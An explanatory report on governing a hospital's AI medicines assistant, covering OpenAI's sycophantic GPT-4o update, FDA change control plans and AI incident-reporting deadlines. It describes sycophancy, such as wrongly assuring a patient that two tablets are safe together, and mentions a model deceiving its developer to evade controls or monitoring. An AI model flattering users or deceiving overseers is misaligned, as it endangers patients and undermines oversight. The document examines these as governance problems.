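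Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval was a particularly bad measure of this fault, because sycophantic answers tend to please users. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and believes this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The training and the user trial therefore shared a bias, which made the trial poor evidence that the training had worked. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't use patient satisfaction as a safety measure, since a patient may be pleased to hear that two tablets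 are safe together when they aren't.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It had expected this update to be minor and had not announced it in advance, so it also promised to announce subtle updates.

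### Approving updates before they happen

Repeating the whole approval for every small change would discourage useful corrections, but approving changes informally would soon make the safety case false. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of AI medical devices a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, as described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again.

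The plan has three parts, which FDA (2024) set out in an earlier version of the guidance: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The hospital could borrow this structure for monthly updates to its medicines reference:

- **Description:** the update replaces entries in the reference and changes nothing else.
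- **Protocol:** software lists the changed entries, and pharmacists grade 20 drafts about each affected medicine. If any draft is dangerous, the assistant hands over all messages about that medicine. The hospital doesn't restore the old entry, since it may contain an outdated dose.
- **Impact assessment:** a wrong entry could affect every patient who asks about that medicine, but a correct one removes old advice sooner.

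If ten entries change, grading takes about 13 hours, compared with 250 for the hospital's original test. This saving assumes that the update affects only those ten medicines. That is plausible for a reference, where software can compare the two editions line by line, but much less plausible for a new language model, because further training can alter the answer to any question.

This method is poorly suited to changes by an outside supplier. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance on plans for medical devices in general, a plan should contain only "a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify and validate, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The hospital can't describe a change its supplier hasn't announced, or inspect the training behind that change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. At that pace, repeating the hospital's full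 test for each update would take 1,250 hours of grading a year.

The hospital can reduce the problem through its contract, which already fixes the model version. The supplier will eventually retire that version, so the contract should also guarantee a list of known changes, a period when both versions are available, and more notice than the hospital needs for a full retest. If the supplier withdraws a version suddenly, for instance because of a security flaw, the hospital has to rely on its pharmacists until it has tested the replacement. NIST recommends that organisations apply their own risk tolerance to third-party systems and treat irregular releases and sparse documentation as warning signs.

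### Reporting incidents

Some incidents must also be reported to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require this of developers of the most capable models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of the Californian law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains New York's reporting rule. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the reporting deadlines.

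| Law | Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk |
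| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days after becoming aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware of it |

The EU deadlines set the latest time a provider may report. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and it may send an incomplete report first. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

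California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury from tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An incident that hurts nobody and does limited damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore not have to report many failures that should reopen their safety cases.

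It is harder to tell when the EU rules apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a later chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended *Article 113*. Digital Policy Alert also lists the duty as applicable from that date to AI covered by the product safety laws in Section A of Annex I. However, most of Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is among the postponed rules, so a provider might argue that it has nothing to report until its system falls under that article. Preparing to report now is safer, since Article 73 contains no later start date.

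If the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device in the EU, Article 73 applies only to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the vendor would report an injury from a wrong dose under the separate rules for medical devices. Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The vendor can stop the assistant immediately, but should notify the authorities before repairing it.

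These reports help regulators and other users of the same model, but they may come too late for the people already affected. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within about five days, well before a 15-day deadline would have passed. So the hospital's own plan requires staff to identify every patient who received a reply based on faulty information and to phone those at greatest risk the same day.
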